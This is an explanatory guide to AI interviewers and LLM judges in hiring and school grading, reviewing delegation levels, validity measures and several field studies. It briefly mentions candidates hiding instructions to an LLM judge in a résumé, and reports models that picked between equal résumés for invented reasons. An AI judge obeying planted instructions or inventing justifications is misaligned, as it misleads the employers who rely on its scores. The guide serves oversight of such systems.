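# AI systems that interview and grade people: how to test and oversee them

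## How AI systems interview, score and rank people

Employers, schools and universities use AI systems to interview, score and rank candidates, who may be job applicants, employees or students. An AI interviewer asks a candidate questions and follows up on the answers. An AI judge scores, classifies or ranks candidates from their answers, essays or résumés. Many of the newer systems run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. Machine marking is older than LLMs. In *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, a guide for US state education agencies, Lorié and Dadey (2026) report that machines have routinely marked written answers for at least two decades.

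### Four jobs under one name

A product sold as "AI hiring" or "AI grading" may ask the questions, score the answers, rank the candidates, or decide what happens to them.

Asking questions produces the answers to be graded. The choice of follow-up questions matters because a candidate who gets a second chance to explain herself will usually end up with more on the record. Scoring grades each answer using a rubric, which is a written set of criteria and score levels. Ranking only compares candidates with each other, so a high rank in a weak field doesn't prove that an answer was good, and even a strong field has someone in last place. Deciding has a consequence for the candidate, such as an invitation or a rejection, or a pass or a fail.

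In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 works on recruitment software, Zhao and Wei (2026) divide the process into still more steps. They object to combining these into one "AI match score" because that makes systems hard to compare and easy to oversell. Early mistakes also limit what later steps can do, since ranking can't recover a qualified person whom the initial search missed. Zhao and Wei distinguish what a system is able to do from what its owner allows it to do. For example, an AI can run a whole interview unattended while a person keeps the final say on hiring. None of the 40 works showed that a system can safely have that final say. The 40 are a selection, so such evidence may exist elsewhere, but anyone selling a fully automatic hiring decision should have to produce it.

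In practice these jobs overlap. *Better Together* (2025) examines an AI-assisted recruitment process in which applicants had to complete a 30–40 minute AI interview before recruiters considered them. Only about 25% of those invited finished it. The rest left the process before any score could affect their chances, so the interviewer was already partly selecting applicants.

### One answer on its way through

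Ines, an invented candidate, has applied to supervise a shift at a parcel depot. An AI interviewer phones her and asks about a time when someone on her team made a mistake. She says a driver had two pallets for the wrong town on his lorry, so she stopped him at the gate and had them swapped. She says she then painted a colour on each bay to prevent a repeat. When the system asks how she knows the colours helped, she says there were three wrong loads that autumn and none after Christmas.

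Speech-recognition software turns the call into text. It gets one word wrong and writes that she painted a colour on each *day*. The recording still has the right word, but every later step uses the transcript.

Next, software assembles a prompt, the text that goes to the LLM, from instructions, the employer's rubric and the transcript. The rubric has four criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. For problem-solving, a 3 means the candidate fixed the immediate problem, and a 5 means she also removed the cause and can show that the problem didn't come back. The score format is the form of judgment the AI judge is asked to give. Here it is a score for each criterion, but the employer could instead have asked for pass or fail, a single number out of 100, or a choice between Ines and another candidate.

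The model gives her a 3 for problem-solving and explains that she corrected the loading error quickly but that her preventive step is unclear. This is a fair reading of the transcript, but the same rubric would have supported a 5 if the transcript had "bay" in place of "day". The explanation helps a recruiter find the relevant passage, but the model generates it the same way it generates any other text, so even a plausible explanation may not be what produced the score.

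Her other scores are 4, 3 and 3, so her total is 13 out of 20. The employer has set the cut-off at 14, meaning that candidates who score 14 or higher advance. Without the slip she would have scored 15.

The recruiter sees a list of 212 names in order of total score, with a green mark beside the 41 who reached 14. He has time for twenty conversations and starts at the top. Ines is on a later page, in grey, and will not get the job, although nobody explicitly rejected her. Whoever entered 14 on a settings page some weeks earlier effectively made that decision.

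### Trained scoring engines and LLM judges

Most of the systems that score state school tests were instead trained on essays that people had already scored. *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, from the Massachusetts education department (DESE), describes the method. Trained people first score thousands of student essays. The system is trained on those essays and scores, and the contractor tests it on further essays that people have also scored. If the system cannot score an essay, a person does. Texas trains its systems on 3,000 human-scored essays, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade*.

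In the traditional version, as Lorié and Dadey describe it, the engine extracts measurable features of the language and relies on the ones that best predict the human scores. Its standard for a good essay comes from those scores rather than from written instructions, so it includes any habits and prejudices of the people who gave them. The engine also has to be trained for the questions it scores. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that the state went back to human graders in 2024 because its contractor's engine had not yet been trained on a batch of new essay questions.

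An LLM judge would not have had this problem. It receives the rubric in words, perhaps with a few sample answers, and can score a question written that morning. This is its main attraction, but it also means an employer can use one without collecting any human scores. A trained engine can't be built until people have scored many real answers, so its makers have something to check it against. Lorié and Dadey say that testing programmes will still need answers from real test-takers to find out how accurate LLM scoring is, but a deployer can run an LLM judge without gathering them.

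The two overlap. Cambium, a large testing contractor, has used language models inside its scoring engines since 2020, set up to pick a score rather than write text. Other developers fine-tune open LLMs on human-scored answers and combine them with older methods. So an official in New Jersey or Texas can be right that the state's engine is not generative AI even if it contains a language model. It is more useful to ask whether the system learned to score a particular question from human-scored answers to it or from written instructions.

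Findings about one kind of system may not hold for the other. Lorié and Dadey report that well-developed engines from before LLMs can agree with human scorers as closely as two human scorers agree with each other. Those engines were tuned on many scored answers to a known question, so the finding is not evidence about a chatbot that has been given a rubric and a stranger's interview. The two kinds also have different weaknesses. An LLM judge's score may change with the wording of the prompt or the order of the candidates, and a candidate can try to hide instructions to it in a résumé. An engine that only counts features of the text doesn't follow instructions, but it may mark down a good essay that is unlike its training examples. State programmes also configure their engines so that identical answers always get identical scores, but somebody has to check whether an LLM judge does the same.

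### Where the systems are in use

No source independent of the vendors has counted AI interviews. The best American figures on AI in hiring come from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, a report by SHRM, a professional association for human-resources staff. In its survey of December 2025, 39% of respondents said their organisations used AI in human resources, and 27% reported using it in recruiting. Much of that use is clerical, such as reading résumés into a database, scheduling interviews and placing advertisements, so the share using AI to judge people must be lower than 27%. Among organisations with 5,000 or more employees, 60% used AI in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Since big employers handle more applicants, a candidate's chance of meeting such a system is probably higher than the share of employers suggests. These figures are rough, because SHRM did not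 weight its sample to match the country's employers, and its report gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.

An academic survey suggests a similar level. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), a hiring experiment, asked 1,725 people how often they use AI for human-resources purposes; 36.3% answered weekly or daily and 26.2% never. According to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal, 20.0% of businesses in the European Union used AI for any activity in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, so at most 20.0% used it to hire in 2025.

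*How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025), from Britain's Institute of Student Employers, has the most detailed breakdown by type of assessment. It separates automation, which applies preset rules, from AI, which learns from data. The distinction matters because a numerical test with an answer key needs no AI, and 57% of employers had fully automated theirs. In-person interviews, group tasks, role play and case studies remained 94% to 100% fully human. AI working alone was most common in game-based tests, at 15%. Of the employers, 62% expected to use AI in recruitment in the future.

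These surveys date from 2025, and use has probably grown since, though it is hard to tell by how much. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) reports a poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software. The poll found that 52% already use structured AI interviews, nearly twice the share SHRM reported for AI of any kind in recruiting eleven months earlier. Growth may explain some of the gap, but some of it surely comes from the different sample and Greenhouse's interest in the result.

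The record is much firmer for schools, because states have to explain how they mark. Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* reports that a machine alone scored about 90% of student essays on New Jersey's state tests in 2025. The contractor expected to send a quarter of responses to people for the new 2026 tests. In Texas, an engine gives every essay in English its first score and people check about a quarter. The state hired almost 10,000 fewer graders in 2024 than in 2023 and saved about $9.8 million, according to The Austin Chronicle. In Massachusetts, the engine scores each essay in grades 3–8 and people re-read 10%, while each grade 10 essay gets one machine score and one human score. All three states use trained engines, so the largest well-documented use of AI judges relies on the older kind of system.

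Universities use AI examiners on a far smaller scale. Oral exams test whether students understand work that an AI may have written, but they take more of examiners' time as enrolment grows. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) finds this limit throughout the research on oral exams and proposes a chat-based exam run by two LLM agents. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes spoken final exams at New York University, for classes of 36 and 37 students, in which LLMs both asked the questions and graded the answers.

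### What can be wrong with a score

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports using a score for its intended purpose. Ines's score of 13 might be decent evidence of how well she tells a story over the phone but poor evidence of how she would run a shift. The same score could therefore be good enough for choosing whom to call back but quite inadequate for choosing whom to hire.

Consistency is the degree to which the same evidence gets the same score across runs, models, orders and wordings. If a second run on Ines's transcript gives 15, her outcome depended on which run the employer kept. A score that varies by chance cannot be strong evidence of anything. But consistency alone is little evidence that the scores are right, because a judge that only counted words would be perfectly consistent.

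Bias is a systematic error that affects one group more than another, so that people who would do the job or know the subject equally well get different scores. For example, if speech software mishears one regional accent more often than others, candidates with that accent lose points for errors in the transcripts, even if the AI judge scores those transcripts consistently. A difference between two groups' average scores is a reason to look for bias but does not prove it, because the groups may differ in what the test is meant to measure. Bias can also exist when the averages are equal.

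### High stakes, and the right comparison

An evaluation is high-stakes when the outcome matters to the candidate, is hard to reverse and is hard for the candidate to contest. This depends on how the system is used, so the same scoring engine may be harmless when it marks a practice essay but not when it marks a state exam. After Dallas schools had thousands of state tests rescored in 2025, some of the pupils whose marks rose could skip remedial English, and one moved to a simpler track toward graduation, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. Government Technology reports that the district limited its requests because it had to pay $50 for every test whose score did not improve. Those pupils had a school district to argue for them, but Ines will never see the wrong word in her transcript, and someone else will have the job by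 the time she could complain.

None of this shows that people would do better. Trained human raters often disagree, as Lorié and Dadey note, and recruiters have their own prejudices. Zhao and Wei point out that agreement with human judgments is therefore not automatically a measure of truth. An AI judge that agrees perfectly with a firm's recruiters also repeats their mistakes. Showing that an AI judge makes mistakes, or that it agrees with the staff, thus does little to show whether people would do better. Tests have to compare whole arrangements, such as a recruiter alone, an AI scoring engine with people re-reading one essay in ten, or a machine and a person each scoring everything. They should measure which arrangement makes fewer errors on the same candidates, and whose errors get caught.

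A tired interviewer misjudges a few people, but a fault in a scoring engine can repeat the same error across a whole state. In Massachusetts, AI grading was blamed for about 1,400 wrong scores in 2025. Repeated errors harm more people, but they also leave a pattern that someone can find. A corrected system can also rescore stored transcripts, whereas an unrecorded conversation between two people leaves almost nothing to check. These records only help if someone reviews them, and 56% of respondents in SHRM's survey reported having no formal measure of whether their spending on AI had worked.

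## Deciding which steps to hand to the AI

An organisation can give an AI one step of an evaluation and keep the others. Each additional step it hands over saves staff time but makes mistakes harder to notice, especially the rejection of good candidates. Most arrangements fit one of four levels.

### Four levels of delegation

At the lowest level, the AI interviews candidates and people judge the answers. This saves the interviewer's time, though someone still has to listen to the recording or read the transcript. Reviewers can still catch most errors, and a recruiter who played Ines's recording would have heard "bay". But they can't recover answers to questions the AI never asked. Zhao and Wei warn that a fluent conversation can still consist of irrelevant questions, or reward a way of talking unrelated to the job.

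At the second level, the AI also scores the answers, and people see the scores when they decide. This saves them most of the listening, but it hides errors in the scores, because a recruiter who already has a score has little reason to open the recording. Ines's employer worked this way, and her recruiter was free to call anyone on his list.

At the third level, the AI rejects everyone below a cut-off and people see only the rest. This saves all the work of reviewing the rejected candidates, who are usually most of the applicants, but it hides nearly every wrongful rejection. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 200 of them would do the job well. The AI rejects 700, including 60 of the good ones. The recruiters see the other 300, of whom 140 are good. The tool looks excellent to them because it has raised the share of good candidates from 20% to 47%, but it has also rejected 30% of the good applicants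 before anyone at the firm could meet them.

At the highest level, the AI makes the final decision. This saves the remaining staff time, but it leaves no human judgments to compare with the AI's. Employers will eventually notice bad hires, but not the good candidates the AI rejected. New Jersey's state tests already work this way for most essays. Mistakes in marking are easier to correct than mistakes in hiring, because the essay stays on file and a person can mark it again, while the job a candidate was wrongly refused goes to someone else.

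### AI interviews with human decisions

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested the lowest level with PSG Global Solutions, a recruiting firm that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines for American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. They randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applications to an AI that interviewed by phone, 13,557 to a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

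The human and AI interviewers used the same guide of up to 14 topics, and both could choose their own follow-up questions. The AI told applicants at the start of the call that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. Applicants who completed the interview then took a half-hour test of English and reasoning. A recruiter reviewed the interview and test scores and decided whether to make an offer. Recruiters judged their own interviews in the human group and the AI's interviews in the AI group, so they always knew which kind they were judging.

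| Share of all applications in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

These are relative gains of 12%, 18% and 17%. Per 1,000 applications, the AI interviewer led to about ten more offers and eight more people still at work a month later. But in a survey, 61% of the firm's own recruiters predicted that the AI's interviews would be of lower quality, and 48% predicted lower retention.

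The AI interviews put more people into jobs, but those who started work were no more likely to stay, with about 82% lasting a month in both the AI-interview and human-interview groups. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a 6% advantage in staying for 30 days among people who had started work, but in the underlying paper that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never turned up. The result is still good for the firm, because the extra hires could easily have been worse. The latest version of the paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), also reports that the productivity of hired workers did not decline. However, a month is a short test in an industry where up to 60% of American workers leave each year.

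### Why the AI interviews may have worked

Jabarian and Henkel's explanation is that the AI reduces variation between interviews. Recruiters using the same guide still hold rather different conversations. If one asks about night shifts and another forgets, two equally good applicants end up with unequal records, and whoever makes the decision can't tell whether the difference comes from the applicants or the interviews. The AI asks applicants more similar questions while still following up on individual answers, which Jabarian and Henkel call "controlled variance". In the 2025 data, half of the AI's interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, a blog post about the January 2026 version, reports that the AI scored 0.59 for similarity to the guide's questions and the human recruiters 0.43.

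This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the AI differed from the recruiters in other ways too. Human recruiters ended about 25% of their interviews early, compared with about 7% for the AI, because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the site. Those short calls lower the recruiters' topic count, even though they aren't bad interviews. The AI was also available at any hour, which may have helped it reach applicants before a competing firm did.

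Recruiters may also have been more generous to interviews they had not conducted. On a three-point scale, they gave the AI's interviews an average of 2.01 and their own 1.90, entirely because they gave the AI's interviews more 2s and fewer 1s. They also gave the interview less weight in their decisions, and the English test more, when the AI had interviewed the applicant. If generosity alone explained the extra hires, those hires should have been less likely to start or to stay, but they weren't. The firm benefits whichever explanation is right, but an employer whose interviewers already follow a script closely should probably expect a smaller gain.

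### Failed calls, slower reviews and applicants' choices

The AI system failed in 7% of its interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to continue with an AI. The results in the table include these cases, and the AI group still did better. But at a 7% failure rate, 700 of every 10,000 interviews would fail, and an employer who treats a failed call as a poor interview would reject those applicants because of a software fault.

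The firm did not hire any faster either. Among remote applicants who went on to start work, the median time from interview to offer decision was 6.69 days after an AI interview and 2.58 days after a human one. This is mostly waiting time, not time recruiters spent working on each case. A recruiter can decide right after speaking to an applicant, while an AI interview waits in a queue until someone reviews it. The median time from application to first day was 22 days with the AI and 19 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

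Whether the AI saves money depends mostly on local wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that in the Philippines a human interview costs $2.48 and an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the vendor's price. At the top price, the AI never pays for itself there. In a high-wage country, where they estimate that a human interview costs $6.37, the AI recovers an assumed set-up cost of $10,000 after roughly 2,000 to 3,000 interviews. Their formula leaves out the time a recruiter spends reviewing an interview that somebody else conducted, so the true saving is probably smaller.

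Applicants didn't seem to mind the AI. Of those who could choose, 78% chose it, perhaps because it could call them straight away. Those who chose the AI scored slightly lower on the tests than those who chose a human (47.5 against 49.8 out of 100 in reasoning). In a survey, applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally overall but found the AI less natural. Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 3.3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% in the human group. These answers are weaker evidence than the hiring records because 14% of the people who received the survey completed it. Applicants knew that a human would judge them either way, so we can infer little from their choice about how they would feel about an AI making the decision.

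The authors have ties to the firm, PSG, which supplied the data. The paper states that PSG had no role in the analysis or in the decision to publish. On August 1, 2025, after the study had ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid position as PSG's Chief AI Economist and a renewed five-year research partnership. Google Cloud's research programme also helped fund Jabarian's work. The authors registered their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder for anyone to pick the favourable results.

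### AI scores with human decisions

Evidence on the second level comes from much smaller groups of finalists. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025; previously titled *Better Together*) reports two experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform whose AI interviews applicants and writes a report on each one. The report rates every required skill on a four-step scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior", and gives an overall score out of 100 and a proctoring score. It also links to the video and transcript, but recruiters seldom used the link, so they usually relied on the AI's judgment of an interview they hadn't conducted or watched.

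The first experiment tested what the report adds when the applicants are the same. Of 4,323 applicants for four technical jobs, only the 1,108 who completed the AI interview entered the experiment. The researchers split them at random between two sets of recruiters. One set saw each applicant's résumé and a computer-generated résumé score, and the other also saw the AI report. Each recruiter drew up a shortlist, and a hiring manager interviewed the finalists and passed or failed them without knowing which group they came from. The pass rate was 46% with the report and 29% without it, counting people who missed the final interview as failures.

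The second experiment tested the AI interview in a normal hiring process for a junior software job with 34,493 applicants. The researchers assigned 25,536 of them to a process with an AI interview and 8,957 to the usual résumé screening. Only 25% of the first group completed the interview. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group, and the hiring manager passed 19 from the AI process and 12 from the résumé process, so the gain of 20 percentage points is a difference of only seven people.

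Both estimates are rough. With standard errors of 8.5 and 11.8 points, the first gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 34 points, and the second could be anywhere from a loss of 3 to a gain of 43. Each recruiter in the first experiment also worked with only one kind of information, so some of the gap may come from one group having better recruiters. Both estimates are positive, which makes it more likely that the report helps, but an employer shouldn't plan on a gain of 20 points.

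Two of the paper's authors, Ali Ansari and Nima Yazdani, list micro1 as an affiliation, so the company that sells the interviewer helped to evaluate it. The interviewer's prompts and its method of combining scores are secret, and the paper states that the researchers had no access to the system's internals.

### Better information or keener applicants

A compulsory AI interview can improve a shortlist by telling recruiters more about each applicant and by removing applicants who won't sit through it. Everyone in the first experiment had already completed the interview, so its 17.5-point gain comes from the added information, not from applicants dropping out of one group. Much of that information seems to concern exaggerated résumés. In the second experiment, 21% of applicants who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill that the AI then rated "Not Familiar".

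The second experiment mixes the two effects. It also gave recruiters in the AI group a larger pool to choose from, which Aka and colleagues estimate accounts for at most 4.5 of the 20 points. Subtracting the first experiment's 17.5 from the second's 20 doesn't isolate the effect of self-selection, because the experiments covered different jobs and the uncertainty in both numbers is far larger than the difference between them.

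The evidence on who dropped out is better. Applicants whom a statistical model predicted would do well in the AI interview were no more likely to complete it than similar applicants with worse predicted results. Five months later, 22.4% of those who had completed it listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16.0% of those who hadn't. Even among those who completed the interview but failed it, the figure was 21.1%. Completing it most likely shows how actively someone is looking for work, which an employer may value but which is different from skill. It may also partly show whether someone has 40 minutes to spare. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) found in *A Brave New World of Hiring* that one-way recorded interviews can put people off too.

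AI interviews can save recruiters time while taking up much more of applicants' time. Aka and colleagues estimate that the AI process cut recruiters' work from about 160 hours to 82, while applicants spent about 4,170 hours in AI interviews, or about 53 hours for each hour recruiters saved.

### Why neither study supports rejection by AI alone

People made the decisions in both studies. Jabarian and Henkel's AI did not score anyone, so their results can't show whether an AI would have chosen well. In Aka and colleagues' study, the AI scored people, but recruiters chose the shortlists and a manager made the final decision.

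The second micro1 experiment came closest to automatic rejection, although nobody had planned it. About 6,400 people completed the AI interview, and 287 of them received the platform's "pass" label. Recruiters were allowed to shortlist anyone, but they concentrated on people with the label. The process was formally at the second level but worked almost like the third. An employer can drift from the second level to the third without changing a setting, just because its recruiters are busy.

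The experiment can't show how many good candidates this screened out. The pass rate among finalists measures the quality of those who got through, so it can rise even while the process rejects many others who would have passed, as with the 1,000 invented applicants. Estimating how many were wrongly rejected would have required sending a random sample of low scorers to the hiring manager, which neither experiment did.

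The scores are also too inaccurate to reject candidates without human review. Aka and colleagues trained a model on résumé data and AI ratings, then tested it on past candidates for junior jobs. It compared pairs of candidates, one who had passed the final interview and one who had failed, and ranked the one who passed higher 79% of the time, up from 62% with résumé data alone. That improvement is useful for building a shortlist, but the model still got about one pair in five wrong. For other jobs the figure rose from 78% to 86%, so the AI interview added less where résumés were already informative.

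Both studies cover a narrow range of work, namely entry-level customer service and mostly junior technical jobs. According to Chicago Booth, Jabarian cautions that current voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles. Neither study included students, so a university that wants AI to conduct oral exams would have to run its own trial.

### Choosing a level

*When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026), a framework for dividing work between people and AI agents, recommends giving agents work where the gains grow with scale, the actions are reversible and people can still inspect the errors. High-volume hiring easily meets the first condition but often fails the other two.

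1. Write down what happens to a candidate whom the system misjudges. If she loses a job or a qualification, a person who has looked at her actual answers should make every decision against her, which rules out the third and fourth levels on present hiring evidence. For a practice essay, the AI can decide alone.
2. Check whether the organisation can undo the mistake in time. It can repeat a broken interview the next day if it keeps the place open, but it can't easily take back a job it has given to someone else. Where a mistake will soon become permanent, put the human review before that point.
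3. Work out the hours. Sixty interviews of 15 minutes take 15 hours, and few employers need an AI for that. Six thousand take 1,500 hours, and there an AI interviewer may be worth having. High volume is a reason to look for savings, but it doesn't lower the stakes for any one candidate.
4. Start with the lowest level that removes the bottleneck, and plan for the next one. PSG's AI could interview at any hour, and the applicants then waited for recruiters to review them. If reviewing becomes the bottleneck, add AI scores and keep a record of how often recruiters choose someone from below the cut-off. If they never do, the AI is in effect rejecting people.
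5. Before letting the AI reject anyone, have people assess a random sample of those it would have rejected, without seeing its scores. If 6 of 70 turn out to be good, the best estimate for a full 700 is 60, though the true number could be anywhere from about 30 to 120. An organisation that isn't willing to lose that many should stay at the second level.

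## Checking that scores reflect ability

An employer shouldn't test an AI judge only by asking people to check a sample of its rejections, because those people may not recognise a good candidate and often disagree with each other. Three kinds of evidence can support a score: it agrees with the scores of trained human raters, it changes when testers deliberately alter a candidate's qualifications, and it predicts how well candidates do later. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025), at the testing organisation ETS, propose best practices for collecting validity evidence when generative AI scores written answers.

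To test agreement, two experienced depot managers could score the recording of Ines's interview with the same rubric, without seeing the AI's score of 13. To test the response to changes, someone could delete from a corrected transcript her remark that there were no wrong loads after Christmas, which is the only evidence that her fix worked. The problem-solving score should fall. If the tester restores the remark and rewords the answer without changing any facts, the score should match the original. To test prediction, the employer would have to hire her and some other applicants, including low scorers, and count the wrong loads on their shifts a year later.

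### Agreement with human markers

Counting exact matches is the obvious way to compare two sets of scores, but it can mislead badly. If human markers give 80% of essays a 3, software that gives every essay a 3 will match them 80% of the time without reading anything. AALHE, an American association for assessment in higher education, describes a project that compared AI and human scores using five measures, including exact agreement, agreement within one point and quadratic weighted kappa. Kappa is a common choice in essay scoring because it allows for luck:

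kappa = 1 − D / C

D is the average squared difference between the two markers' scores for the same essay. C is the same average after shuffling one marker's scores at random among the essays. Kappa is 1 when the two markers' scores are identical and 0 when they are no closer than shuffled scores. The software that always answers 3 would also get 0. Because the differences are squared, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point one.

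Kappa also depends on how varied the sample is. Suppose an AI and a teacher give the same average score, differ by one point on half the essays and agree on the rest, so D is 0.5. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 point, C is 2 and kappa is 0.75. In a more uniform class, with a standard deviation of 0.6, C is 0.72 and kappa drops to 0.31, although the errors are the same size. A vendor can therefore get a higher kappa by testing on a mixture of excellent and terrible answers. A deployer should calculate kappa on its own candidates and look separately at those near the cut-off.

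LLM scores can agree well with human scores. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) compared a traditional scoring engine with LLMs prompted in several ways. With well-designed prompts, the LLMs approached the engine's performance. But both departed from the human scores for students still learning English. The overall gaps were larger for the engine and subtler for the LLMs.

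*Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, a review of LLM scoring in second-language tests, concludes that the evidence supports cautious use in practice exercises and low-stakes tests. Two of the four studies that looked for measurement bias found that scoring severity differed for weaker learners. The typical subgroup had only 34 people, so the studies that found no difference could easily have missed one.

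All these comparisons treat the human score as correct. When four professional recruiters scored the same 100 interviews for Avery and colleagues, their scores had a correlation of 0.66, where 1 means that scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. If the recruiters' errors are independent, even a perfect measure of what they were looking for would correlate with any one of them at only about 0.81, the square root of 0.66. An AI judge could exceed that only by reproducing that recruiter's mistakes. If the recruiters share a prejudice, an AI with the same prejudice will agree with them more closely than a fair AI will. Agreement is therefore the weakest of the three kinds of evidence when the humans err, because a more accurate judge can get a lower agreement score.

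*From Text to Insight* (2026) used a better human benchmark than ordinary evaluators alone. It compared both LLMs and ordinary human evaluators with the consensus of separate experts on 744 pieces of written work. This design can show whether the AI is closer to the experts than ordinary evaluators are, which comparing the AI only with ordinary evaluators cannot.

### Résumés with a known right answer

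Testers can avoid relying on human opinion by constructing two candidates, one of whom is better by design. Castleman, Shen and colleagues did this with 186 real job advertisements in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026). They split each advertisement into required and preferred qualifications and had an LLM write a résumé with all the required qualifications and none of the preferred ones. They then made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding the same number of preferred ones. The correct choice in each pair was known because one candidate had every qualification the other had, plus at least one more.

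Nine LLMs compared the pairs, and each could choose a candidate or decline to choose. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model picked the better candidate. Where the table gives two figures, the lower is for résumés written by Claude and the higher is for those written by Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
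| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

None of the nine models chose the stronger candidate at least 95% of the time when the candidates were one qualification apart, a gap that is probably common among applicants for a competitive job. For eight of the models, 84% to 94% of failures were refusals to choose. Llama 3.1 8B instead chose the weaker candidate in 65% of its failures.

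Counting wrong picks separately from undecided cases changes which model looks worst. On software engineering jobs, the two Llama models were right about equally often, in 72% and 74% of pairs, but the larger one picked the weaker candidate in about 2% of pairs and the smaller one in about 14%. An employer who sends undecided cases to a person could use the larger model. That protection is lost if the software forces the model to choose so that it can rank every candidate.

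Castleman and colleagues also tested the models on equally qualified candidates, where the right response was to decline to choose. For software engineering jobs, GPT-5 declined 98% of the time and Gemma 3 12B only 37%. Some models acknowledged that the candidates were equal but then chose one for an invented reason, such as better formatting, when the two résumés were formatted similarly.

The test is easier than real hiring. When the researchers built pairs from anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit, accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on average. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 97% to 92% and Llama 3.3 70B from 72% to 43%. Real candidates also tend to have different strengths. Ines has run a shift but might lack a forklift licence that a rival has, and constructed pairs can't show which matters more. Passing the test shows only that a model can detect plain differences, though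 a model that fails is unfit for the job.

These models are all more than a year old, and newer and larger ones were generally more accurate, so current leading models would probably score higher. But a vendor may still be using a small, cheap model. The employer can check the system's accuracy by testing it on pairs built from its own job advertisements.

### Following candidates for a year

Prediction is closest to what an employer wants from a score. Avery and colleagues advertised three real technology jobs in the United States (programmer, web designer and content creator) and received 3,296 applications over about two months from April 2024. Most applicants were invited to a one-way interview, where they recorded an answer of up to two minutes to each of five standard questions. The analysis of scores covers 1,019 completed interviews.

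Both the AI and the recruiters scored every interview with the same rubric. The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while the AI received only transcripts. The AI was a commercial scoring engine trained on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts, so it was not an LLM following written instructions. About a year later, the researchers looked up the candidates on LinkedIn and found roughly 80% of them.

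The table shows how much each outcome's probability rose with a score one standard deviation higher. That is about the difference between an average candidate and one who scored higher than five in six candidates.

| Outcome about 12 months later | AI score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 points | +3.9 points |
| In work, among those unemployed at the start | +7.9 points | +1.2 points |
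| Senior job title | +6.1 points | −1.2 points |

About 44% of candidates found a new job or role, but the chance was roughly 51% for those whose AI score was one standard deviation above average. The AI's score was a statistically reliable predictor of all three outcomes, and the recruiters' score only of the first. Adding the recruiters' score to the AI's barely improved the prediction of who would find a new job.

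The AI's lead is less certain than the table suggests. The gap between the two scores is not statistically significant at the 5% level for new jobs or for unemployed people finding work. It is clear only for seniority, which is the weakest evidence because the researchers had not registered that outcome in advance and some candidates may already have held their senior titles when they were interviewed. Both scores also explained little, with the AI's accounting for 2.0% of the variation in who found a new job and the recruiters' for 0.6%.

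The AI's scores correlated at 0.43 with the recruiters' scores, well below the 0.66 among the recruiters themselves. An employer that had tested the tool only for agreement with recruiters would probably have rejected it, even though it predicted new jobs better than they did.

The shortlist also depended on whether recruiters or the AI did the scoring. Men made up 59% of those interviewed, 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the AI's. In the top tenth, men made up 63% of the recruiters' list and 42% of the AI's. Black, Hispanic and Native American candidates made up 32% of those interviewed, 30% of the recruiters' top tenth and 42% of the AI's. These differences alone can't show which shortlist was better, but Avery and colleagues found no sign that either score predicted new jobs less well for women or for minority candidates.

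### Three habits of the recruiters

The recruiters' scores started low in the late morning, rose around midday and rose again in the evening, although candidates were assessed in random order. The AI's scores for the same candidates, plotted against the hour at which a recruiter assessed them, showed no such drift, so the evening candidates weren't simply better. The recruiters' scores also predicted new jobs less well as the day went on.

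The recruiters seem to have formed an opinion of each candidate in the first two minutes and kept it. Their scores for the later four answers all had correlations above 0.80 with their score for the first, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI. This might be because strong candidates answer every question well, but adding the recruiters' scores for later answers barely improved the prediction of who would find a job, whereas adding the AI's later scores kept improving it.

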